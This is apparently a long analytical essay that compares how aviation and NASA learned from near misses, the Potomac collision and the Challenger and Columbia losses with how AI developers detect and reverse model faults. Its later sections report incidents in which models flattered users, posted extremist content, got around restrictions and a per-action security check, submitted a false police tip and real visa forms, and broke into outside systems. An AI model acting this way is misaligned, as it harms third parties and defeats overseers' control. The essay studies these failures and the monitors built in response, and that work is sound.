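The FAA had placed a helicopter route along the Potomac River, beneath the path airliners take to one of the airport's runways. A helicopter flying over the eastern bank at the route's maximum height of 200 feet would pass about 75 feet below an airliner on the normal descent. The gap was smaller further out over the river. The two aircraft collided at about 300 feet.

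NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) assembles what was already on record about airliners and helicopters near the airport:

| Record | Kept by | Period | Encounters between airliners and helicopters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar: less than 1 nautical mile apart sideways and 400 feet vertically | FAA | October 2021 to December 2024 | 15,214 |
| Radar: less than 1,500 feet apart sideways and 200 feet vertically | FAA | October 2021 to December 2024 | 85, included in the row above |
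| Pilots' voluntary reports to their airlines | Airlines | February 2020 to October 2024 | 85 of 16,116 reports |
| Controllers' compulsory reports | FAA | March 2013 to March 2024 | 90 of 172,518 reports |
| Confidential reports | NASA | 1988 to 2024 | 33 |
| Army near-miss reports | Army | October 2019 to February 2025 | None |

Not all of the 15,214 encounters were near misses. Controllers often let a helicopter pass close to an airliner if the helicopter's pilot says he can see the airliner and will avoid it, and the radar counts do not distinguish these cases. The Black Hawk's crew had twice said they could see the airliner. But 85 of the encounters were much closer, which is more than two a month over 39 months. In each of them, the margin depended on both pilots being about where they were supposed to be.

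Most of the information about the danger came from the near misses, and the collision count alone revealed very little. Airliners made 944,179 takeoffs and landings at the airport in those 39 months without hitting a helicopter. By the rule of three, that record alone rules out only a risk above about 1 in 315,000 per takeoff or landing, which would still allow almost one collision a year at the airport's level of traffic.

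Some reports described the danger closely. In April 2024, nine months before the collision, a pilot told NASA that a collision warning had sounded during the approach along the river because a helicopter was about 300 feet below. Air traffic control had not mentioned the helicopter. The pilot suggested timing airliners' approaches so that they would not cross above helicopters on the river.

### Why nobody put the warnings together

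The FAA had no standard definition of a close encounter, and its analysts did not routinely compile the distances between aircraft from either of its two radar-based systems. It had stopped updating its public database of near collisions in 2021 because of a software change. In 2022 it introduced a process for examining such risks across many flights, but suspended the process after three months to revise it.

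One of the measures that analysts did follow was misleading. TCAS can give a crew two levels of warning. A traffic advisory tells them that another aircraft is near, and a resolution advisory tells them to climb or descend. Airlines track resolution advisories closely, and on that measure Reagan National looked better than average, with 13.9 per 10,000 flights compared with 21.7 nationally. But TCAS suppresses resolution advisories when a descending aircraft is below 900 feet, because it would produce too many false alarms there, and that was where the helicopters were crossing. About half of the airliners using the airport did not record traffic advisories for analysis.

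The helicopters provided even less data. Of 523 flights along the relevant part of the route in the 13 months to January 2025, about half went above the height limit at least once. The Army did not notice, because it had no flight-data monitoring for its helicopters. Defense Department policy required such a programme, but nobody had funded one. The brigade's pilots had filed no hazard reports in the year before the accident.

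Neither PSA Airlines nor the unions representing its pilots and the controllers had identified an unusual risk of collision with helicopters at the airport. But according to NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026), local controllers and helicopter operators had raised concerns about known conflict areas, and the FAA did not act on their recommendations. Price (2026), in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, also describes people in the FAA's air traffic organisation fearing retaliation if they raised safety issues. Legal protection for people who report problems is of limited use if they expect their managers to punish them informally.

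In 1974, United had no channel for passing its warning to TWA. By 2025, nine systems held information about the collision risk over the Potomac, but no organisation had both the job of combining it and the authority to move the helicopter route.

### Recommendations that nobody has to follow

The FAA acted quickly after the fatal collision, though it could have fixed the route years earlier. It immediately restricted helicopter traffic near the airport. Six weeks later, on 14 March 2025, it removed the dangerous section of the route from its charts. This was a week after the date of the NTSB's urgent report, and the investigators judged that it went further than they had asked.

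Progress on the wider problems has been much slower. The NTSB's final report made 33 recommendations to the FAA, and in September 2026 the board judged the FAA's responses to 11 of them "unacceptable" (Shepardson, 2026, *US NTSB says one-third of FAA answers to safety recommendations are ‘unacceptable’*). The board uses that label when an agency disagrees with a recommendation, offers an alternative that would not solve the problem, or takes too long.

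The main dispute concerns ADS-B In, cockpit equipment that receives and displays the positions other aircraft broadcast. About 20 seconds before the collision, the airliner's crew got only a general "traffic" warning. They were busy, and had been trained not to manoeuvre on that warning alone. The NTSB's simulations indicate that ADS-B In could have alerted them 59 seconds before impact and shown them where to look. The board has long urged wider use of this equipment. In November 2024, two months before the collision, the FAA rejected an earlier recommendation for it on some smaller passenger aircraft, saying that existing rules were adequate.

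The FAA has since said that it supports requiring the equipment, and its head told Reuters in July 2026 that the agency could proceed without Congress but would prefer direction from lawmakers. The House and Senate have passed different bills. The FAA has also reviewed helicopter routes in four cities and is reviewing them in six major ones. The National Academies warned in *Stronger Aviation Safety Management and Collision Protections Needed* in November 2026 that some of the hazards around Reagan National remain. Ryan (2026) reports in *National Academies Warns of Continued Safety Risks at DCA* that the same study found the FAA had not consistently checked whether its corrective actions worked.

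Many other countries do not get as far as disputing recommendations. International rules generally require a final accident report within a year, but countries publish one for only about half of the accidents they investigate under those rules, an IATA executive says in Claims Journal's *Publication of Air Crash Probes Falls Short, Safety Advocates Say* (2026). China has still not published its final report on a 2022 China Eastern crash. Some investigators lack expert staff, and some governments are reluctant to publish when they suspect a deliberate crash. Meanwhile, airlines elsewhere may be flying the same aircraft with the same weakness.

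### Can AI companies copy these methods?

Higgins thinks AI companies should form their own version of the Commercial Aviation Safety Team. Others who work on AI safety doubt that most of aviation's methods would transfer. Cockpit checklists work because engineers and pilots know enough about how aircraft fail to decide what to put on them. Researchers often can't predict how a new AI model will fail. If a company adopted expensive airline procedures that did not fit its problems, its staff would find that they could skip steps without visible harm, and the procedures would become a ritual. The likely result is what the sociologist Diane Vaughan calls normalization of deviance, in which a group comes to accept a departure from its own standards because nothing bad has followed.

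This is a good argument against copying checklists, but a much weaker one against copying how people in aviation report mistakes, as some of the people who make it accept. A checklist only covers hazards its author already knows about, while NASA's reporting form has a blank space for describing hazards nobody has thought of. TWA didn't know about the misunderstanding that killed the people on Flight 514, but a United crew could have described it in a few sentences. A poorly understood technology should produce more surprises of this kind, so its developers have more to gain from hearing about them. Crew resource management may transfer to AI for a similar reason, since a junior engineer who sees a problem with a planned release is in much the same position as a first officer who thinks the captain is making a mistake.

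Reporting still depends on people recognising that something has gone wrong. The United crew knew that they had nearly hit a mountain, but someone who gets a plausible wrong answer from an AI model may never find out. Aviation has had this problem too. Boeing 737 MAX pilots, for example, did not know about the software that would cause two crashes.

Organizations can also collect reports without acting on them. Controllers around Reagan National filed over 170,000 compulsory reports in eleven years, including 90 about close calls with helicopters, but the helicopter route stayed where it was. An AI company could collect reports just as diligently and still leave a dangerous fault in place. It would need to make someone responsible for reviewing all the reports together, and give that person the power to delay or withdraw a model. An outside body could also help by publishing its verdict on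 each of the company's responses, as the NTSB does with the FAA's. That would not force the company to fix anything, but its customers and regulators could see which warnings it had left unanswered.

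## How the shuttle programme learned from few flights

The warning about the space shuttle's boosters was much less scattered than the one about helicopters near Washington, which was spread across nine systems. NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which was responsible for the boosters, and Morton Thiokol, which built them, had known about the weakness that destroyed Challenger for more than eight years. NASA had already flown 24 missions with it when engineers from Marshall and Thiokol argued about it for hours on the night before the launch.

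### How the O-ring limit moved

Each booster was a stack of four steel cases full of solid fuel. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between the cases, and a layer of putty was meant to keep the burning gas from touching them. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that a pressure test in 1977 had shown the joint bending open when it should have closed, which loosened the rings. A Marshall engineer, Leon Ray, called leaving the design unchanged "unacceptable", but Thiokol did not think the bending would cause significant problems.

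In 1980 NASA listed the joint as a part whose failure could destroy the shuttle, with the second ring as a backup. After more tests, Marshall conceded in December 1982 that the second ring might not seal once the joint had bent. NASA's rules required a backup, so officials waived the rule days before the next launch. Several managers continued to describe the second ring as a backup.

Hot gas first burned a ring on the second flight, in November 1981, to a depth of 0.053 inches. Nobody raised it at the readiness review for the next flight. When rings burned again in February 1984, Thiokol calculated that gas could eat away at most 0.090 inches, and a laboratory test showed that a ring could still seal with 0.095 inches missing. Although the tolerable amount of damage had originally been zero, NASA accepted this margin of about 5% and kept flying.

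In June 1985 inspectors found that a ring from another booster joint, at the nozzle, had lost 0.171 inches and had never sealed. The second ring had held, but it was burned too. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, imposed a launch constraint, a formal bar on flying until someone resolved the problem or justified going ahead. He then waived it for six flights in a row. Five days before Challenger's last flight, staff recorded the problem as closed, so no waiver came up for that launch. Thiokol had asked for the closure while still working on a repair. Brian Russell, the engineer who wrote the request, told the commission he did it because he was asked to.

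Diane Vaughan based her idea of normalization of deviance on this history in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* lists production pressure, poor communication and workplace culture among the causes she identified. Most of these decisions followed NASA's normal procedures, with a calculation and a signature. Each time the damage got worse, the engineers calculated a new limit that the damage did not exceed, and each safe landing made that limit look reasonable.

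### The night before the launch

The forecast for 28 January 1986 was about 31°F, and the coldest joint on any earlier flight had been at 53°F. Thiokol's engineers recommended not launching below 53°F. George Hardy, a senior Marshall engineer, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule the night before a launch, and that NASA might have to wait until April to meet it. Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to talk alone and took about thirty. One of them told Robert Lund, the head of engineering, to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat". Thiokol then recommended launching.

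In testimony to the Presidential Commission, Lund said that Thiokol had always had to prove to Marshall that it was ready to fly. That night his team found itself trying instead to prove that the motor would fail, and it could not. Roger Boisjoly, the engineer who argued hardest against launching, could not quantify the danger. Feynman pointed out to him that it was impossible to prove the seals would fail, since five of them did not fail even on the flight that killed the crew.

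Donald Kutyna, an Air Force general on the Presidential Commission, told Mulloy that if he had just spent two hours arguing with Boeing about whether an airliner's wing would fall off, he would at least mention it to the pilot. Marshall's managers had not told the two senior officials above them in the launch decision about their own discussion. The commission noted that nobody had thought to invite a safety representative to it.

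### The warning in the temperature data

Boisjoly could have calculated a figure from the earlier flights. NASA had recovered the boosters from 23 of the 24, and on seven of those 23, heat or gas had affected O-rings in the joints between the cases. In the discussion before the Challenger launch, managers compared the temperatures of those seven flights and saw no clear pattern. The coldest flight had the most damage, but the flight with the second most damage had flown at 75°F.

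They mistakenly left out the 16 flights without damage, all of which had flown at 66°F or above. With those included, all four flights at 63°F or below had damage, compared with three of the 19 warmer ones. (The commission counted 20 warmer flights, but the boosters from one had sunk.) If temperature made no difference, there was about a 1 in 250 chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones.

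NASA also suspected that its own leak test was causing damage. Before a flight, technicians forced air between the rings to check the seal, and in early 1984 they raised the test pressure in the joints between the cases to 200 pounds per square inch. The air blew holes in the putty that could focus hot gas on the rubber. In the nozzle joints, where the pressure was raised twice, the share of flights with damage rose from 12% to 56% and then 88%. All four cold flights came after the pressure was raised in the joints between the cases, so pressure might have explained their damage. But the cold still mattered, since among the 15 flights tested at the higher pressure, all four cold ones had damage in those joints and only two of the eleven warm ones did.

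The statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley carried out a full analysis in *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle* (1989), whose introduction Cherry, in *Challenger*, reprints. The two boosters had six joints between cases, each with one primary O-ring. Dalal and his colleagues gave each of these six rings a probability p of damage that depended on the joint's temperature t in °F. They used logistic regression, which fits a straight line to the logarithm of the odds:

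ln(p / (1 − p)) = 5.085 − 0.1156t

Every degree of cooling multiplies the odds of damage by about 1.12. That adds up quickly:

| Joint temperature | Chance of damage to each ring | Expected damaged rings out of six |
|---|---|---|
| 75°F | 3% | 0.2 |
| 65°F | 8% | 0.5 |
| 53°F (coldest earlier flight) | 26% | 1.6 |
| 31°F (Challenger's last launch) | 82% | 4.9 |

A damaged ring usually did not cause a disaster, because gas also had to get past the first ring and the second had to fail. Allowing for those steps, Dalal and his colleagues estimated that the chance of a catastrophic joint failure was at least 13% at 31°F and about 2% at 60°F, so waiting for a warmer day would have removed most of the risk.

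These estimates are shaky, because 31°F is 22 degrees colder than any flight in the data, and the curve might bend in between. But Thiokol had other evidence that cold was dangerous, from an experiment that needed no flights. In 1985 its engineers squeezed an O-ring between metal plates and then moved the plates apart as the joint would. At 100°F the rubber stayed in contact with the metal. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not recovered after ten minutes, when the engineers stopped the test. In a real joint, the rings had well under a second to seal.

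The link between cold and damage was also visible a year before the accident. By January 1985 NASA had recovered boosters from 14 flights, and the three coldest flights all had damage, which would happen by chance about one time in 36. The next month, Thiokol told Marshall that low temperature had made leakage past the first ring more likely. Its analysis was 18 pages long, but by the time it reached NASA headquarters it had shrunk to one chart that did not mention temperature.

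More launches would therefore have added to evidence that NASA was already failing to use, and could even have made matters worse. If the risk at 31°F was 13%, Challenger had an 87% chance of surviving, and its success would have made it harder to argue against launching on the next cold morning.

### Foam on more than a hundred flights

The loss of Columbia is better evidence that a longer record was not enough to expose a danger. The shuttle's designers had required that the fuel tank shed no debris, because parts of the spacecraft's heat shield were so soft that a thumbnail could mark them. On the first flight, debris damaged the shield so badly that NASA replaced more than 300 tiles. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), debris caused damage on every flight, leaving an average of 143 dents. The board notes that the longer run of strikes did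 not expose the danger, although one would expect it to.

Some of the largest pieces came from a foam ramp near the struts that held the spacecraft to the tank. In 1983 the ramp lost a 19-by-12-inch piece. NASA opened a formal investigation and closed it after repairing the tiles, but there is no record that it corrected the cause. After a larger loss in 1992, one office called the damage an "accepted flight risk", while another decided the foam was not a safety issue. Engineers came to call such strikes "in-family", meaning they had seen the problem before and believed they understood it.

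In October 2002 a piece of foam from the ramp hit one of the boosters. For the first time after a known loss from the ramp, managers declined to classify it as an anomaly that had to be resolved before the next launch. They asked the tank project to find the cause by a date after the next flight, then postponed that deadline until after Columbia's flight as well. Foam from the same ramp struck Columbia's wing in January 2003.

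Only a few of the 112 missions NASA had flown by then tested what a large piece of ramp foam could do, though the number of flights made the foam look thoroughly tested. The board found six earlier losses from the ramp, two of which nobody had noticed at the time, so managers knew of four cases in which the crew had survived. By the same reasoning as the rule of three, four survivals cannot rule out a risk of death as high as 53% per loss.

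### What the low flight numbers did

Flying rarely still hurt the programme. Aircraft designers can raise speed a little at a time, while a rocket has to reach about 17,500 miles per hour on its first trip to orbit. NASA tested the shuttle's main parts separately and put a crew on the first orbital flight. In July 1982, after only four test flights, President Reagan announced that the shuttle would be "fully operational" from the next flight. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, NASA was in a hurry because it wanted approval for a space station and because Europe's Ariane rocket had begun competing for commercial satellites.

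NASA had justified the shuttle with a plan for 50 flights a year, but in 1985 it flew nine. It had expected to prepare a returned shuttle for its next flight in 10 working days, but the average was 67 days. Each flight cost over $140 million, and delays affected paying customers and later missions. Two spacecraft due to leave for Jupiter in May 1986 would have had to wait a year if they missed their launch dates. The pressure to launch on time came from NASA's own plans, and the Presidential Commission found no evidence that anyone outside the agency had pushed for Challenger's launch.

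NASA's attempt to fly more often also reduced what it could learn from each flight. It held Challenger's readiness review while the previous mission was still in orbit. That mission's boosters came back with burned O-rings four days after the review. The shuttle's brakes also had major damage, and the manager responsible for them learned the full extent of it two days after Challenger was lost.

Pilots who fly constantly drift from procedure in the same way. *Reduction of Normalization of Deviation (NoD) Using a Socio-Technical Systems Approach* (Xu, Gardner and colleagues, 2024) cites a business jet that crashed in 2014 because its crew tried to take off with the flight controls locked. The pilots had skipped the full control check before 98% of their previous 175 takeoffs. Studies have also found that crews abandon only 3 to 4% of unstable landing approaches, although procedures require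 them to break off and try again.

Airlines have a better chance of catching the drift, because recorders measure it on ordinary flights. Xu and colleagues, most of whom work for Boeing, helped a Chinese airline find out why its pilots continued unstable approaches. After the airline made changes, its recorders showed crews breaking off these approaches more often. Xu and colleagues do not say how much more often, or compare the airline with one that made no changes, so the result is only mildly encouraging.

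### Why the pattern came back

After Challenger, NASA redesigned the failed booster joint and reviewed every part whose failure could destroy the shuttle. Each had to be approved again or redesigned. The National Research Council's *Post-Challenger Evaluation of Space Shuttle Risk Assessment and Management* (1988) found that NASA used the written case for keeping a part to justify the existing design, and that it made little effort to find creative ways to eliminate the possible failures. NASA had fixed the joint but kept its habit of writing a justification for each known danger.

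NASA already knew about the foam problem during the Challenger inquiry. Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle programme's manager, cited the agency's handling of it as an example of good risk management. *On Signals, Response, and Risk Mitigation* reports that astronauts and the head of NASA's mission-safety office were worried about the heat-shield tiles in 1988. But by 2002 managers had a new deadline, for completing part of the International Space Station. In *The Accident's Organizational Causes*, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board says safety staff often accepted critical risks without evidence, even when they had the tools to assess them.

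The board explained both accidents in Vaughan's terms. This supports her theory less than it seems to, because she wrote most of the relevant chapter herself, as *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* notes. The dates, waivers and measurements in the two investigations still support much of her account.

After Columbia, NASA removed the foam ramp and had crews inspect the heat shield in orbit. The next shuttle to fly, in July 2005, lost a large piece of foam from another part of the tank. The foam missed the spacecraft and the crew landed safely, but this time NASA treated the near miss as a reason to ground the shuttles again and redesign that part too, as BTW Media recounts.

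### Does cheap repair protect AI companies?

The computer scientist Lee Pike argued in November 2025 that it took a disaster to reset NASA's approach to risk, and that AI had not yet had its Challenger. He thought one might come from a medical device, for example, as in the 1980s, when software errors led the Therac-25 radiation machine to overdose six patients. He wants regulators to hold AI to the existing standards for medical devices and aircraft software before such a disaster happens. The loss of Columbia makes the case for acting early stronger than he suggests, because NASA's reset after Challenger did not last. An AI company that became cautious only after a disaster might not stay cautious either.

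The drift could begin with a single release. Suppose a company decides not to release any model that falsely claims to have finished a task in more than 1% of tests. The next model does so in 1.3%. Because the previous model scored 0.9% and caused no known harm, the company releases the new one and raises the limit to 1.5%.

The main difference from the shuttle is that an AI release is easier to reverse. In August 1985 Thiokol had 43 ideas for fixing the joints between the cases, but some of the long-term solutions would have taken years. OpenAI restored an earlier version of GPT-4o in about a day. A manager who can undo a release that quickly has much less reason to explain a problem away, which should weaken the drift.

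But rollback can also become an excuse, as the second O-ring did. Managers kept relying on that ring after it was no longer listed as a backup in their own documents. A rollback works as a backup only if someone notices the fault in time, the harm is reversible and the developer still controls the copies. A company that says "we can always withdraw it" at every release may stop checking whether those conditions hold.

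The shuttle's tiles suggest that this danger is serious. Technicians could replace damaged tiles between flights, which was far easier than redesigning a booster joint, and this helped lead the programme to treat foam strikes as a maintenance job rather than a safety problem. An AI company would be doing the same if it corrected the answers users complained about and closed the case without finding out why the model gave them. A quick repair protects users when the company uses the extra time to look for the cause, so it should keep the problem open until it finds one, even if the complaints have stopped.

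## What fast release and withdrawal of AI models has caught and missed

Four failures between April 2025 and October 2026 give some evidence on how soon AI developers notice a fault and how much of the harm a rollback undoes. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) distinguishes several times in such a failure, including when it happened, when the developer detected it and when the developer told the people affected. AI companies have usually acted quickly once they knew of a fault, but in some cases they took months to find it.

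### A flattering update that passed its tests

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One of them used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users as an extra reward in training. Together, the changes made the model sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check.

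The update did well in OpenAI's automated tests, but none of the tests required before a release measured flattery. The small group of users who tried the update liked it. Their trial was unlikely to expose the flattery because it relied on signs of approval such as thumbs-up ratings, and OpenAI had just trained the model to win approval.

Some expert testers said before the launch that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the numbers, launched the update, and later called that the wrong decision. Roger Boisjoly was in a similar position to the testers on the night before Challenger's last launch, when he could not put a figure on the danger. OpenAI had a better excuse than NASA's managers for going ahead, because it could withdraw the update and was not putting a crew at risk.

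The staged rollout gave little protection because it finished before anyone was sure of the problem. The update had reached all users by Friday, but the problem was not clear until Sunday. VentureBeat (2025) describes widespread reports of excessive flattery, including support for outright delusions. By Tuesday free users had the earlier version back, and paying users were due to get it later that day, according to The Decoder (2025). OpenAI took about three days to detect the fault and two more to reverse it. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says 500 million people use ChatGPT each week, so at most that many were exposed, and many of them will have made requests that flattery could not affect.

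A slower rollout would have reduced this exposure, but only in part. Suppose staff need to see N messages from a faulty version before they recognise the fault, users exchange r messages a day with it, and a reversal takes L days. The total number of messages exchanged with the faulty version is then

N + rL

Releasing an update to fewer users reduces the number of messages it handles while the company is reversing it. At ChatGPT's volume in mid-2025, a two-day reversal would mean up to 5 billion messages, or 250 million if only 5% of users had the update. But the update still has to handle the same number of messages before staff notice the fault, and that takes longer with fewer users. To lower that number, the company needs a test that looks for the fault.

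OpenAI has since added checks for flattery to its pre-release tests and promised that bad behaviour can block a launch even when user trials go well. These changes are better than NASA's practice of replacing damaged tiles because they address how the fault reached users. They don't show which other traits the company's tests fail to measure.

### Grok's sixteen hours

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, answers users publicly on the social network X. Maginative reports that an update to the code around the model went live at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July 2025. The update made Grok pick up views from existing X posts, including extremist ones. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler".

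The faulty code was active for 16 hours. Users of X spotted Grok's posts, and xAI thanked the network's "millions of users" for helping it identify problems quickly, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025). Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content* reports that the company began deleting posts and froze Grok's public account on Tuesday evening, but people could still talk to Grok privately. Anyone reading X that day could have seen the posts, and deleting them did not remove the copies people had made.

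xAI said that the fault was independent of the underlying language model. A developer can therefore change how a chatbot behaves without releasing a new model at all. A count of model versions, such as Anthropic's 38, understates how often a developer has the opportunity to introduce a fault.

Musk gave a less reassuring explanation a few days later. He wrote that he had spent hours trying to steer Grok away from such behaviour through its standing instructions, but too much "garbage" was coming in from the underlying model. Both explanations could be true if the update triggered a tendency the model already had from training. In that case, xAI removed the trigger within a day but left the tendency in place.

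### A model that OpenAI paused in-house

Staged release worked better when the first users were OpenAI's own staff. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026, is about a model built to work alone for very long periods. The model had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry, and OpenAI was letting a limited group of employees use it under monitoring.

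Earlier models usually gave up when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying. OpenAI had designed its tests around shorter tasks. Once the model spent an hour finding a way past a restriction so that it could publish a result on a public website, although staff had told it to report only on an internal channel. Another time it evaded a security check through a series of steps that might each have looked acceptable. It described its purpose in its comments to the user, but the company's controls checked only one action at a time.

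OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It trained the model to remember its instructions over long sessions, and added a monitor that reads a whole session and can halt it. Staff then replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. It restored limited access, and several weeks later had seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards that succeeded.

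The replays are good evidence about the failures OpenAI already knew of, though the company says they don't always reproduce the original behaviour. The weeks with no recorded serious failures are weaker evidence. If staff ran 1,000 long sessions in that time, the serious failure rate could still be as high as about three per thousand by the rule of three, and the record includes only failures that the monitor detected or a user noticed. OpenAI gave no dates for the pause, so we don't know how quickly it detected the failures.

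Safer use by staff also did not make OpenAI's agents safe everywhere. Around the time OpenAI published this account, some of its agents allegedly broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, during a cybersecurity test, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026).

### The false police tip and the visa forms

On the night of 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page belonged to the Philadelphia police and asked for information about an unsolved murder. The model filled in the form, falsely claiming to have seen someone who matched the description. Anthropic discovered this on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police on 7 October. The police said their system had flagged the tip as spam, so it never reached detectives, but they called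 the delay "unacceptable".

Another model was supposed to practise on a copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, it found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications, none of which the department processed. The first came in May and the other 19 in August, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026). Anthropic could have prevented the other 19 if someone had noticed the first, a missed opportunity similar to the one that preceded the crash of TWA Flight 514.

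Anthropic had told Haiku never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but it had not ruled out submitting forms. Like a cockpit checklist, the instructions covered only the hazards that the people who wrote them had thought of.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) also describes models exploiting a basic software flaw, reaching restricted data and getting around the limits of a web-fetching tool. It calls the real-world impact of the known cases "minimal". That seems fair, though the impact was small partly because of the police spam filter. The company responded quickly once it knew. Sizov (2026), in the Ukrainian article *Anthropic Cannot Reliably Control Its AI-Based Agents*, reports that Anthropic switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it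 was confident it could control its agents.

### How the delays compare with aviation's

NASA's worst delays came between finding a flaw and fixing it. Inspectors found the first burned O-ring soon after the shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, but no shuttle flew with a redesigned booster joint until September 1988.

| Fault | From first occurrence to detection | From detection to correction |
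|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's flattery | About 3 days | About 2 days |
| Grok's extremist posts | Less than 16 hours | Within the same 16 hours |
| False police tip | 72 days | At most 11 days |
| Burned O-rings on the shuttle | Soon after the flight | Nearly 7 years |
| Foam lost from the shuttle's tank ramp | Soon after the 1983 flight | Over 20 years |

NASA had few flights and inspected each returning spacecraft closely, so it saw the damage, but it explained the damage away. AI companies have far too many conversations and tasks for staff to review them all. The companies can correct a fault within days of finding it, but they may not find it for months.

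NASA grounded the shuttle for 32 months after losing Challenger and for nearly 30 months after losing Columbia. The pauses at AI companies have been much shorter or narrower. *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Axios, 2026) reports that Anthropic paused some training and some cybersecurity tests in the summer of 2026 after models broke into outside systems. The company later delayed pretraining its next leading model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and the model's alignment. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no particular incident had prompted the delay (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*).

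A short pause can be careful, since changing software takes less time than redesigning a steel joint. NASA's long pause did not make the shuttle safe, because it still had the foam problem when it flew again.

A better comparison for a rollback is an airworthiness directive, a regulator's order to address a defect in a type of aircraft in a specified way by a deadline. In October 2025 a JetBlue Airbus A320 dropped suddenly in flight, injuring passengers. About four weeks later, Airbus warned that intense solar radiation could corrupt data in a flight-control computer, and regulators issued emergency directives. About 6,000 aircraft needed work, which for most meant restoring an earlier version of the software. Airlines finished nearly all of it within about three days, so aviation can carry out a rollback almost as quickly as OpenAI did. The main difference was that the affected A320s had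 to be fixed before they carried passengers again, while OpenAI kept the faulty model running in ChatGPT until the replacement was ready.

A fast response can also hide an inadequate repair. Nine days after a Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, the FAA ordered airlines to add pilot instructions to the flight manual. Boeing had not yet corrected the software that contributed to the crash when another MAX crashed in Ethiopia four months later, killing 157 people. The FAA then grounded the aircraft for 20 months. OpenAI's Sunday-night change to GPT-4o's standing instructions was a similar stopgap, but the company began replacing the model the next day.

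AI has no established equivalent of a grounding order. eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington* reports that on 12 June 2026 a US Commerce Department export-control directive effectively forced Anthropic to switch off Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, three days after their launch. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that personality clashes contributed to the hasty use of a "blunt instrument". The episode shows that a government can get a hosted model withdrawn very quickly, but it is much weaker evidence that officials can identify a fault and tell the developer what repair would be enough.

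### What a rollback cannot reach

Withdrawing a model changes its future answers, but people may already have acted on the earlier ones. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a user who pretended to have an eating disorder while GPT-4o was at its most flattering, and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness. ChatGPT's reply included "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger". Someone who was really ill could have received the same reply and followed it for days before the rollback. OpenAI acknowledged that many more people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice than a year earlier. A company that keeps conversations could search them for dangerous replies and warn the people who received them, which would help those users more than restoring the old version.

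Actions in outside systems are harder still to take back. OpenAI quickly withdrew the result that its long-running model had published without permission, but other people working on the same public challenge had already seen it. Six later record-setting entries cited it, including one from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. The result was a harmless improvement to a training method, but withdrawing it would have achieved just as little if it had been confidential data or instructions for an attack.

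A developer cannot recall a model after publishing its weights. If GPT-4o had been an open-weight model, OpenAI could have published a corrected version, but people who preferred the flattering one could have kept running it.

Customers may also depend on the version a developer wants to withdraw. Businesses that adopted Fable 5 in June 2026 got none of the 60 days' notice that Anthropic normally gives. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, people who had grown attached to the older model protested, and the company restored it for paying users within days. A developer that expects such protests has a reason to delay withdrawing a model that people like because it flatters them.

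A rollback may restore a version that is also faulty. Withdrawing the April update to GPT-4o made the model more balanced, but did not show that the earlier version was not sycophantic. OpenAI staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time before the update.

### Faults nobody was looking for

These cases are good evidence that AI companies can correct a conspicuous fault within days. They provide much less evidence about inconspicuous faults, because the public knows only about failures that someone noticed and disclosed. Grok's fault was very easy to notice because it appeared in public posts praising Hitler. A model that gives slightly wrong medical advice in private conversations could continue for much longer, because few patients would notice and no other user sees the answer. A fault that affects only some users, as Anthropic's service faults did in 2025,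 is also harder to spot.

Even a deliberate search can miss serious failures. In July 2026 Anthropic reviewed about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which Claude might have had internet access. It found three incidents in which models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a set-up mistake had connected them to the open internet.

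The review had missed another batch of transcripts. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic found the batch in August while preparing material for METR, an independent organisation investigating the incidents. It contained a fourth break-in, from January, which had gone undetected for about seven months. Anthropic found the break-in partly because an outside body was going to look at the records.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a later, much wider search, which scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access. Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

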